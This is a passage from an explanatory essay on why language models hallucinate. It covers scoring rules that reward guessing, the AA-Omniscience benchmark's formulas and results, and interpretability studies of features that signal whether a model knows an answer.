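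A model that can search the web doesn't need to have memorised a date, which seems to weaken the argument about facts seen once. They reply that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing, and that searching doesn't help a model count letters.

A more serious difficulty is that the proof applies to base models, while most people use assistants. Post-training can move a model away from the probabilities of its training text, and δ may then be large. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, citing GPT-4's loss of calibration during reinforcement learning. Their explanation of why assistants still guess therefore depends on their argument about grading. They don't test that argument by training the same model under two scoring rules.

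Shi and colleagues' experiment supplies some of the missing evidence, because most of their models abstained far more often once training rewarded abstention. This shows that rewards affect abstention, but not that public benchmarks determine the rewards developers use, since a developer can penalise wrong answers in training and still publish a simple accuracy score. Models from different companies also guess at very different rates, although the companies compete in the same rankings. Competition for a high score may encourage guessing, but it evidently doesn't force every developer to train models to guess.

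The scoring rule also treats every error as equally serious, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as a wholly invented one. Its only categories are right, wrong and "I don't know", which don't fit a reply that hedges, leaves out a doubtful detail or asks what the user meant. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge all of this. They also say the ideal penalty would depend on the harm an error does in each use, but think that would be impractical to work out for a general test.

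### A test that subtracts wrong answers

A benchmark based on similar reasoning appeared two months after their paper. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) of the AI testing company Artificial Analysis describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. In its launch announcement, also titled *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the company explains that a failed attempt can be useful in programming, but a model should never make up factual information.

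The models have no search tools, and another language model grades their answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. With c, p, i and a for the number of questions in each of these groups, in the order correct, partial, incorrect and not attempted, the three measures are:

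accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model either got wrong or declined. It leaves out the questions the model got right, so it differs from the share of all answers that are false. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines 10, its hallucination rate is 30/40, or 75%. Its accuracy is 60% and its index is 30.

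The index subtracts as many points for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. By Kalai and colleagues' formula, this corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. But the prompt doesn't mention a penalty or a threshold. The model is instructed to give just the answer and to be clear if it doesn't know or needs more context or tools, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A model that is 60% sure would gain points on average by answering, but it could reasonably interpret this prompt as a request to abstain.

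The benchmark therefore measures guessing after an invitation to admit ignorance, and models may guess more without that invitation. It also leaves little room for hedging. In one of the grader's examples, a model replies that it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment, but it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The correct answer is Ginet, but the reply counts as not attempted.

When the benchmark launched, only three of 36 models scored above zero. The index values for GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in this table come from their rounded rates.

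| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 26% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | about −10 |

Haiku finished ahead of GPT-5 despite giving fewer than half as many right answers, because it declined far more of the questions it couldn't answer. A program that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues suggest a later version could subtract only half a point for a wrong answer. That would raise the scores of models that attempt questions, but it would also lower the confidence threshold for guessing from a half to a third.

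### Knowing more and guessing more

By September 2026, the best scores on the original benchmark were much higher. Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience*, listed GPT-6 Astra first with an index of 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 just behind with 43. Fable got 67% of the questions right, so its index means it got about 24% wrong. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model when the benchmark launched, had got 36% right and about 31% wrong. Of the 38 points between Fable and Opus, about 31 come from more right answers and only 7 from fewer wrong ones.

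Fable's hallucination rate comes to about 73%, compared with 48% for Opus. There were far fewer questions that Fable couldn't answer correctly, but it guessed on a larger share of them. Some of this difference may reflect which questions those were, since a model with more knowledge may come closer to the right answer even when it is wrong, which would make guessing more reasonable.

Astra scored 44, almost the same index, with fewer correct answers than Fable but also fewer wrong ones. The three highest accuracies on the page all belonged to Claude models, and the lowest of them was 65%, so Astra's was at most 65%. With an index of 44, its hallucination rate could then have been no more than about 64%, even allowing for rounding. Its lower accuracy means that it either lacked more of the facts than Fable or declined to answer more often.

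In October 2026 Artificial Analysis revised the questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The company removed those that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected others and added new ones. Most models score lower as a result, and the new scores aren't directly comparable with earlier ones.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* calls the index the Net Score. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its Net Score implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong, which gives a hallucination rate of about 69%. Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%, which together with its Net Score implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and fewer than 5% wrong. When Carbon gives a definite answer, it is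 right about 93% of the time, compared with 76% for Fable.

Which model is better depends on how much a wrong answer costs. This table applies different penalties to the same answers.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 56 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 |
| 9 | −130 | 18 |

Fable is ahead if wrong answers are not penalized, and the two are almost level with the half-point penalty that Jackson and colleagues suggest. The lower rows may be unfair to Fable, because its prompt did not mention that a wrong answer would lose 3 or 9 points. Fable might have declined more questions if the prompt had stated the penalty, as Kalai and colleagues recommend.

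Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate in version 1.1, at 4%. The news article *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports a rate of 88% on the original questions for an earlier Google model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The questions have changed since then, but probably not enough to explain such a large difference. Developers seem able to change how readily their models guess.

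A low rate alone doesn't make a model useful, though. Argon's Net Score isn't among the three highest, so it can't have answered more than about 49% of the questions correctly. It may know less than Carbon, or it may decline questions it could have answered correctly. Asking it the declined questions again and telling it to guess would help distinguish these explanations. On the original benchmark, the lowest rate was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined nearly everything.

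Artificial Analysis also includes the results in its Intelligence Index, a general ranking of models. Accuracy makes up 10% of the index, and 100% minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. This partly meets Kalai and colleagues' request, since a widely used ranking now penalises guessing. But rewarding a low hallucination rate is awkward, because the rate can rise when a model learns something.

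Suppose a model gets 2,040 of the 3,000 questions right, gets 660 wrong and declines 300, which is close to Fable's record. It then learns the answers to 100 of the questions it used to decline. Its accuracy rises from 68% to 71%, but its hallucination rate also rises, from 69% to 77%, because the same 660 wrong answers are now a larger share of the 860 questions it didn't get right. Its contribution to the Intelligence Index falls from 8.36 to 8.30 points. The Net Score doesn't have this fault and would rise from 46 to 49.

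The benchmark has other limits. All the questions are in English, and GPT-5 helped write and filter them, which Jackson and colleagues admit could favour related models. Every question also has one correct answer, so the benchmark measures how models handle their own ignorance, not whether they notice a false premise.

### How a model could tell that it doesn't know

A model needs some signal that it lacks an answer in order to decline the questions it can't answer. Kadavath and colleagues looked for such a signal in 2022 by having a model propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. These estimates improved when the model was first shown several of its own attempts at the question. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. These predictions partly generalized to new kinds of question, but were less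 well calibrated there. The predicted probability of success also rose when the prompt included a document with relevant information, so it depended on more than how hard the question sounded.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) later looked for the signal in the activations of Google's Gemma 2. *Do I Know This Entity?* used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features were active for names the model could correctly state facts about, and others for names it couldn't. The same features distinguished the two groups for sports players, films, songs and cities.

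When the researchers strengthened a feature for unknown names, the chat version of Gemma declined to answer questions about well-known people and things, and it invented details about unfamiliar ones when they strengthened a feature for known names. They had found these features with a tool trained on the base model, so the model could apparently recognise names before it learned to refuse, and post-training may have connected that ability to refusal.

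*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, March 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when someone asks a question, and features for familiar names switch it off. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers basketball because his name suppresses the default. Michael Batkin is an unfamiliar name, so the default stays on and the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

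A model can recognise a name without knowing the fact it is asked for. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. Anthropic's explanation is that his name was familiar enough to switch off the model's default of declining to answer, although it couldn't recall one of his papers. If so, models should be most likely to invent minor details about well-known people. Kalai's birthday could be such a case, because his name is on many papers that don't give the date. This is only a guess about DeepSeek-V3, because Kalai and his colleagues didn't examine its activations.

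These interventions show that the features can control whether a model answers, but not that most refusals depend on them. Anthropic's method uses a simplified copy of the model that captures only part of the original's computation, and the published examples are cases where the method worked well. Questions about names may also be unusually easy to explain in this way. A maths problem with a missing number contains no unfamiliar name, so a model would need some other signal to decline it.

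We also can't tell from the benchmark why Fable guesses so much more than Carbon. Fable may be worse at estimating whether it knows an answer, or its training may have taught it to answer even when it is uncertain. A probe trained to predict whether Fable's answers are right could help distinguish these explanations. If the probe gave low estimates for most of the 22% that were wrong, Fable would have had the information it needed to abstain.
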